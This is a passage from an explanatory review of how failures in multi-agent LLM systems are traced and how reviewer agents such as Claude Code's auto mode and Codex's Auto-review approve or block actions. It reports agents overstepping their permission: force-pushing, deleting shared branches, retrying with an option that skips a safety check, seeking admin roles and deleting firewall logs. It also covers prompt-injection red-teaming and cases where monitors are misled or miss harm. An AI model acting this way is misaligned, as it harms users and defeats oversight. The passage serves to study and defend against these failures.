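Better models seem to account for much of the progress since 2025. The Magentic-One traces came from Zhang and colleagues' collection. GPT-4o found fewer than 10% of the decisive steps there with any of the three basic methods, while GPT-5 alone found about a third. The comparison is rough because Barke and colleagues used a sample of the traces and relabelled them under their own definition.

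The rules can also point to a symptom rather than the cause. In one run, Magentic-One's orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The diagnostic system attributed the failure to a content-policy block at step 51, long after that mistake.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works backwards from the final symptom, following which steps used information from earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which agents keep retrying without progress. It then selects up to four steps that may have caused the failure and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. On Zhang and colleagues' traces, the method beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 points for Magentic-One and 4.40 points for the generated systems.

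A developer also needs to know what the agent did wrong. In *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a model first checks, for each type of error, whether the whole trace supports the claim that it occurred, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model then looks for the agent responsible. The researchers score the results with F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct and the share of real faults found into a score out of 100. On their main set of traces, the method scored up to about 54 for naming faulty agents, or 62 with extra training, but no more than about 12 for naming both the agent and its type of error.

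Given these results, automatic tracing is more useful for finding patterns than for identifying which agent caused a particular bad payment. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the Magentic-One agent that made the most decisive errors overall, even though they were usually wrong about the step where an error occurred. Tracing is also cheap. A one-pass version of Barke and colleagues' system cost about $0.18 per trace, while their human annotators needed 20 minutes or more.

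### Watching for unusual paths

The methods above start once somebody knows that a run has failed. A monitor has to detect the failure, preferably while the agents are still working.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that starts with a map of the system's design, in which each agent and tool is a point and lines show which agents may exchange messages or call which tools. As the agents work, the monitor builds a second map of the messages and calls that actually occur, with their times and contents. It looks for agents that act outside their roles, suspicious messages, and longer paths that could form an attack. If the invoice assistant called the bank directly, the monitor would detect the call because the design map has no line between them.

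But many bad payments follow a normal path. The misread bill, the bill with the fraudster's account number and the bill the manager was holding back all go from the mailbox to the assistant, the finance sub-agent and then the bank. To tell them apart from good payments, the monitor has to judge what the messages mean. SentinelAgent uses a language model for this, so text that misleads the other agents might mislead the monitor too. He et al. assume that no attacker has compromised the monitor.

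In tests on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, the monitor detected unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and agents working together to cause harm. These two case studies show that the design can catch such problems, but they cannot establish how often it would miss them or raise a false alarm.

*LumiMAS* (2025), another framework for monitoring agents as they run, covers failures such as prompt injection and hallucination. Most of these fall into MAST's first two groups, and few involve verification. A company that relied on such a monitor might not learn that its critics were missing errors.

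*AgentSoV* (2026) measures how unusual each step is by predicting the system's state after the step, as a list of numbers, and calculating the squared distance between the prediction and the actual state. It found the exact faulty step in 37.5% of cases on a test of tool use and 39.3% on Magentic-One. On another test, where a run could contain several faults, it identified the exact set of faults 46.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5 reading one step at a time. GPT-5.5's first guess was right 67.9% of the time, so it usually found one fault but rarely all of them.

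Testers can measure detection more directly by planting faults, because they then know which agents are faulty. Lee and colleagues did this when they tested MA-Mesh, but they gave no figure for false alarms. The collections of Zhang, Chen and Barke contain only failed runs, so testers can't use them to check whether a method that finds a culprit in every failed run would also accuse agents in successful runs.

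### Whether more agents make a system easier to observe

Designers sometimes argue that dividing work among agents makes a system easier to observe, because agents with separate roles have to put what they know into messages. Step 4 of the invoice trace is such a message, and a monitor could compare its amount with the supplier's earlier bills. A single agent would leave no such message, but it would still have to make a tool call to pay the bill, and the monitor could check the amount there.

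Messages also leave out information. The finance sub-agent received an amount but never saw the scan, so its part of the trace contains no evidence of the misreading. Kim and colleagues found that teams take more turns than a single agent. The longer traces are harder to diagnose.

How the team is organised also affects how easily a failure can be traced. He et al. note that when agents work in a fixed order, a monitor can match a deviation to a particular stage. An orchestrator may choose a different path each time, so there is no standard path to compare against. If agents share stored notes, a false entry may do no visible harm until several rounds later.

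The available comparisons don't clearly show that failures are easier to trace in teams of agents than in single agents. Chen and colleagues included SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, and treated its planning and tool-use modules as the parts that could be at fault. With full traces, their model found the decisive step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. In Barke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with rules and a checklist did slightly better on the single retail agent than on the multi-agent Magentic-One, in runs of similar length. The tasks differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of adding agents.

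The evidence is better for recording more about the existing agents. Chen and colleagues raised step accuracy from 17% to 30% by adding inputs and settings to the traces, without changing the agents. For the invoice company, that means keeping the scan and the exact text each agent received.

### What a trace can prove about permission

Suppose the company investigates the £1,480 payment that the manager was withholding because half the goods arrived broken. A reliable trace can show when the finance sub-agent paid, which credentials it used and which message it acted on. If the trace includes the manager's request, it can also show that the manager asked only which invoices were due. That is good evidence that the assistant went beyond the request.

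The payment may have been approved even if the trace records no approval. The manager might have approved it by phone, or a company rule might let the assistant pay any bill under £2,000. The trace may also mention an approval that nobody gave. The fraudster wrote that the finance director had approved payment to the new account, and a complete trace would include that sentence.

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They do not count a record of which agent acted as permission information. The log must explicitly record something like the permissions granted, their scope or their limits.

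For a payment, the company would need a record of who approved it, which supplier, account and amount they approved, and when the approval expires. Software outside the agents' control should write that record when the person gives the approval. Otherwise, an agent could invent an approval or remove evidence of its actions, as the update agent in the Australian-led guidance did by deleting firewall logs for an insider.

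Even a genuine approval may not be valid. If the manager can approve payments only up to £1,000, a record of the manager approving £1,480 is evidence of a breach. An investigator has to know the manager's limit to recognise the breach, and by the time they investigate, the bank has already sent the money.

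## Reviewer agents that approve or block actions

A reviewer agent makes its decision before a tool call runs, so it could have stopped the £1,480 payment instead of explaining it afterwards. Two reviewers in everyday use oversee coding agents, which write software and run shell commands (typed instructions that can read, change or delete almost anything on a computer). Anthropic's Claude Code has a reviewer called auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. In both products, a separate model call makes a decision that the user used to make.

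### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. It calls the result approval fatigue, which NIST calls consent fatigue. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

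Attentive people can also have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful person approves 99.9% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they push back more when a question seems worth reading, although plans also leave more room for reasonable disagreement than single commands do.

Many users avoid the prompts, and for them the alternative to a reviewer agent is often no review at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let almost any command run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority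 of users inside OpenAI had approved every command that begins with "python".

### Auto mode: rules first, then two checks

Auto mode uses ordinary rules to let the safest actions through. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect those edits later. It can also do anything that matches a narrow rule the user has written, such as running a particular code formatter. Auto mode suspends the user's broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

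Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. It starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. If not, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This second check is slower and more expensive, but most actions pass the filter and don't need it.

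In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

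The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, since an attacker's instructions usually enter through web pages and files.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

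For the invoice company, a reviewer of this kind would read the manager's question about which bills were due and then a request to pay £1,480. It could notice that nobody had asked for a payment. It would never read the white text in the fraudster's email, so that text could not mislead it directly, but it also could not tell whether the new account number came from the email or from the company's records. If the manager had asked for the week's bills to be paid, the reviewer would have little chance of catching the £14,800 misreading, because the scan is a tool result and the reviewer would not see it.

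When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, auto mode has since March become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, and its default classifier has moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions. If they return no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, so a broken reviewer can halt the work but does not let unreviewed actions through.

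### Auto-review: a second agent at the edge of the sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can change only certain folders and has no network access by default. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks for approval. Under Auto-review, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

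Trębacz and colleagues separated the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, although it rarely does. At the invoice company, it could open the scan, see that the amount was £1,480, and question a payment of £14,800. It would also read the fraudster's claim that the finance director had approved the new account. Anthropic found that extra material made its own classifier worse, but this may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and different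 instructions.

An agent whose action is denied must choose a substantially safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let the user approve that action.

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

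| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and denied seven. Only three requests interrupted somebody, whereas all 720 would have without the reviewer. The snapshot measures how much less work people had to do, but not how many of the denials were right or how many of the approvals were wrong.

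### How often the reviewers are wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Stage | False-block rate, ordinary actions | Miss rate, real cases | Miss rate, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
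| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, and it can release them. It therefore lowers the false-block rate but can't lower the miss rate, and it raises the miss rate if it releases a harmful action.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody later flagged. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer might also find harder to catch.

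OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Its 9.7% miss rate doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, whose 17% miss rate comes from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories. When they included every category, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they judged that many of the extra misses were not serious.

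The false-block rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. But if users approve almost everything, some of the other 0.9% may be dangerous actions that they approved without scrutiny. The rate also depends on the denominator, since seven denials are about 1% of the 720 reviewed actions but 0.07% of all 10,000.

### When dangerous actions are rare

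Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode blocks about 8 of the dangerous actions and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about one in six blocks is correct, despite the low false-block rate.

The fast filter alone would stop about 9 of the dangerous actions, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower check removes about 810 of these false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. If the actions were payments, and each false block cost the invoice company £25 in checking and delay, using the fast filter alone would catch one more dangerous payment at an extra cost of about £20,000.

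OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in an earlier tool that comments on proposed code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write the value of a comment as P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm). They accepted somewhat more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a checker that wastes their time.

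The share of blocks that are correct also depends on the agent under review. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In September 2026, it reported that its later model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If a better agent proposed 5 dangerous actions in 10,000 instead of 10, the same reviewer would make about 4 correct blocks and still make 40 false ones, so only one block in eleven would be correct. That share would be lower because the agent had improved, but a team could easily conclude that its reviewer had become worse.

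In both products, a false block usually does little harm because it goes back to the agent, which may retry, and not to a person. But retries give an overeager agent more chances to get something dangerous past the reviewer, which is a good reason to limit repeated denials.

### Reviewers compared with people

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

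The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, or 937.

People would probably do better at their own work than they did in this setting, and an engineer guarding a live database might do much better. The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about how they responded to the prompts.

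The commands also favored auto mode because they were clearly dangerous and, since the study had swapped them in, probably had little to do with the user's request, which is what the classifier looks for. Real overeager actions often look like a reasonable next step. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have stopped in this study, so the study compares only miss rates.

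Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did poorly, since they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Showing them fewer prompts would have helped only a little. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have expected to approve whatever appeared.

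That complicates both companies' advice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and in March it wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of such changes. People can review a change carefully only if they have enough time and knowledge to judge it. Even experts may defer to an agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, and the decisions were about statistical analysis, not dangerous commands, but the trial still suggests that experts who nominally make the decision often follow the agent.

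Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions for milder problems, auto mode's share with serious harm will be lower even if it prevents no harm.

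### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and began missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore did not come only from memorising the examples.

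Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July 2026. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action, such as fraud or the theft of private data. The firm tested both products with their reviewers and in modes that let the agent act without approval.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
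|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models as the zero, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had at most two left to stop. Nearly all the protection came from the models themselves, which mostly did not follow the planted instructions.

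For GPT-5.6 Sol, successful attacks fell about 70%, from 137 to 42. This drop is much better evidence that an extra layer helps, though the sandbox probably accounts for some of it, because the unreviewed mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. The test therefore doesn't show that auto mode is better than Auto-review, which would require testing both reviewers on the same agent. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

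Even for the Claude models, zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode, so the result doesn't measure what an attacker who adapts to the reviewer could achieve. Anthropic acknowledges that such reviewers can be misled, as do Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, and neither company offers its reviewer as a guarantee of security.

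### Harm that a command's text does not show

A reviewer can also approve a harmful action because what it reads contains no evidence of the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes a standard command that follows instructions stored in the project. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, but in another they delete the source code and its history. The command is the same in both projects, so a reviewer that reads only the command has to give the same answer for both.

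Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to consider what an action would really do. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the classifier can read it in the tool call that created the file. It can't read a script that was already in the project, because it doesn't see the contents of files the agent opens.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly destroyed a file. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode with other companies' models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so their results are evidence about the design more than about the product Anthropic sells. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The same agent caused harm in 71.6% of them without an approval step, but that run used a different test program. On a broader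 set of 682 tasks, where more of the harm was visible in the commands, the rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval step.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before a reviewer decides whether to approve it. Software records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect, then summarizes this in a short report for the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state.

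The researchers also varied what Caper's reviewer could read, which separates the value of the evidence from the value of a stricter reviewer.

| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

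Without the report, the reviewer prevented harm largely by treating every action as suspect. A prediction of the effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false blocks, because the effects were still uncertain. Only the observed effects let the reviewer distinguish dangerous tools from harmless ones. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, using the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

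The reviewer still had to be a capable model. With a weaker one, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to defeat it.

The method works when software can undo the rehearsal. Software can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it may not be able to recover money that has left the bank. For payments, the invoice company would need the bank to offer a test mode, or would have to give the reviewer other evidence, such as the supplier's account number from the company's records.

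### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer lowers the miss rate only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions, both check every action, and either can block it. Together they miss 2.9% of dangerous actions (0.17 × 0.17) if their errors are independent, but still 17% if they always miss the same ones.

For cases in between, we can use the correlation φ from the discussion of voting. Two reviewers with the same miss rate m both miss a dangerous action with probability m² + φm(1 − m). Kohli measured an average φ of about 0.39 among nine models on a language task. At that value, the combined miss rate would be about 8.4%, roughly half the rate for one reviewer but nearly three times the rate for two independent reviewers. The extra reviewer would also add false blocks. If these were independent of the first reviewer's,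 the total rate of false blocks would rise from 0.4% to about 0.8%, or from 40 to 80 in the earlier example. Requiring both reviewers to agree before blocking would remove most false blocks, but with independent errors it would raise the miss rate to 31%.

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers fail independently. Wu and colleagues' results show that reviewers that read only text share a blind spot for what a command's code does, and switching models would not remove it. Sharing a model may add to the problem. Trębacz and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI used the same underlying model to write and review code. The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Its comments led to a change 53% of the time on people's code and 46% on Codex's. The model may be worse at noticing its own kinds of mistakes, or the bugs in Codex's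 code may have been harder to find. The researchers concluded that the reviewer remained similarly useful on both.

A person's errors aren't necessarily independent of a model's either. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Adding the testers would have cut auto mode's miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 9.5%. This suggests that some of the same commands were hard for both people and auto mode's classifier to judge.

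As with voting, a second reviewer helps most when it has different evidence from the first, such as the observed effects of a command. But more evidence about the action would not have prevented most of the misses that Anthropic examined, because the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

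## Whether a reviewer agent can tell what was authorised

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes to a program that other people review before accepting. The agent chose to do this with a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a shared copy and can destroy other people's work. The classifier identified the command as dangerous but treated the user's request as consent. In another kind of miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

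A reviewer has to judge separately whether an action is dangerous and whether someone entitled to permit it has done so. Deleting a database is dangerous even when its owner has asked for it. Reading the scan of an invoice is harmless, but a supplier who got the assistant to read it would still have no right to see the scan.

### Harmless actions that nobody permitted

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent which emails to archive or delete. The agent gives suggestions, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a few promotional emails. The user loses nothing important, so a test that looked only for harm would count this as safe.

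Their benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and each task lists actions that the user's instruction doesn't cover. Agents took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action caused direct harm and 20.8% when it did not. A reviewer that looked only for danger would miss the harmless cases.

Other defences trace where the information behind an action came from. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, show why this doesn't establish whether the user authorised the action either. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, the agent may need to look up Alice's account number. The number affects the payment, but the user still chose the recipient. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, leaving the action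 and the permission unchanged. A score designed to detect attacks moved towards "attack" in all 24, and on average it moved further than when they changed the recipient to someone the user hadn't chosen.

Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure auto mode*, says that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

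A reviewer agent can best tell what was authorised when the request is specific. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. The request had named the permission, so the classifier could compare the action with it.

### When an agent's instruction looks like the user's

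When one agent passes work to another, the user's original request can be lost. In a sub-agent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. The office manager asked only which invoices were due, but a reviewer that sees just the finance sub-agent's conversation finds an instruction to pay £1,480 and a matching tool call.

Auto mode therefore compares the task with the manager's question before the sub-agent starts, while the question is still available, and can block the task. Anthropic described this check in March 2026, but according to its *Choose a permission mode*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 did not examine the task description before a sub-agent started.

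The classifier then reviews the sub-agent's actions under the same rules it uses in the main session. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reads its full history of actions, because a hostile web page or document could have redirected the sub-agent partway through. If this check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the sub-agent's results but still delivers them. The warning may stop the orchestrator from relying on a bad result, but it can't reverse a payment the sub-agent has already made. Anthropic's March results don't include separate miss rates for these checks.

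A handoff can also lose the limits on a request. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes how a goal can survive every handoff while the user's restriction weakens and then disappears. The manager might say "pay this week's bills, but not the one for the broken goods", and the assistant might pass on only "pay this week's bills" to a sub-agent. A check at that handoff can compare the two instructions. If the sub-agent then delegated part of the work to another agent, a similar check might have only the shortened version to work from.

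The same thing can happen within one conversation. If a user says "don't push until I review", the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode looks for that sentence in the conversation each time it makes a decision. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, the sentence can disappear. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to last.

### Writing the scope down

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer's mistakes depend on missing instructions. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change, but the request often left out some of those limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked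 to a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so.

The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the products' reviewers approved most of them. The researchers then sent the recorded actions back to the reviewers without running them. They did this once with the original requests and once with an added scope statement, which named the environment, owner and software component that the agent could touch. (For branches, it named the protected ones instead of a component.)

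| Product | Miss rate in the original runs | Miss rate on repeat, original request | Miss rate on repeat, with scope statement | False-block rate on repeat, original request | False-block rate on repeat, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex comes from two runs. The paper's abstract reports the drop in miss rates for 132 of the actions, but the detailed results give the same figures for all 143. The numbers for Claude Code are especially uncertain because its agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its reviewer judged those 24 three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16. With the scope statement it missed two, and that drop is much larger than the variation between repeats.

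In the original runs, the reviewers barely distinguished authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, while Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code blocked 46% and 37%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Making these reviewers stricter would probably have blocked many more authorised actions too.

For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool result included the rule that made the action out of scope. A person reading the same material could not have known the rule either, though a careful one might have asked, so it may be unfair to call all of these approvals misses. The high miss rates reflect how reviewers perform when nobody states the limits more than how well they apply limits they know. The rates are also not comparable with the 17% that Anthropic measured on its own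 employees' cases.

The results with scope statements are closer to a best case. The researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a company writing its own would leave gaps. The tests also had no attacker trying to get an out-of-scope action approved.

### Stronger models and more context

A stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues gave each reviewer a stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it reached the slower second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

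More information about the targets did not help on its own either. The researchers tested nine models, in ten configurations, with the same review procedure. With the original requests, the overall miss rate was 58%. It was 62% when the reviewer could also read tool results, and 59% when it was also told each target's current owner and status. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a reviewer that hasn't been told to protect colleagues' files.

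The same information became useful once the reviewers had the rule. The scope statement alone cut the overall miss rate to 9%. Adding tool results cut it to 2%, and adding the targets' details cut it to 1%. The effect was clearest for cancelled jobs, because a cancellation command may contain only a job number. With the scope statement but no tool results, reviewers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could look up whose job it was. This is a drawback of hiding tool results from auto mode's classifier.

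Some errors came from treating the absence of serious danger as permission. Codex's reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how well the user's request authorises it. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, despite the low authorisation rating. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned a mitigating factor, such as the action being small or reversible.

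Scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Telling an agent its limits may therefore do more good than improving the reviewer, if the agent is trying to follow instructions.

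### How often models respect a stated permission

In those tests, nobody asked the agents to go beyond their scope. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested what ten models do when somebody does ask. The tests ran in April and May 2026, and the models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were deciding on their own actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about separate reviewers.

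The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but it comes from a person or document with the necessary authority in only one. For example, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list by email. In the first scenario, the software running the agent has verified that a colleague wrote the memo. In the second, the author is an outsider whose identity the software could not verify. A model passes only if it sends the list in the first scenario and not in the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

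The researchers varied the information that the software gave the model. A source label identifies each document's author and shows whether the software has verified that author. A scope list shows the actions that the current session permits. In the last row of the table, the software also blocks every unauthorised action, which shows the most that perfect enforcement could achieve.

| What the model received | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
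|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Scope list | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both signals | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| Both signals and perfect blocking | 62.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

In the few remaining pairs, the model acted only when it should have refused. Without either signal, the two halves of each pair look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. Starting without either signal is realistic. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source programs that connect agents to chat channels and tools, and none told the model what the user was allowed to do.

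With both signals, models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. But they completed only about 61% to 63% of authorised requests, whichever signals they received. Part of the shortfall comes from the test's five-turn limit. Excluding runs that reached it raises the figure with both signals from 63% to about 67%.

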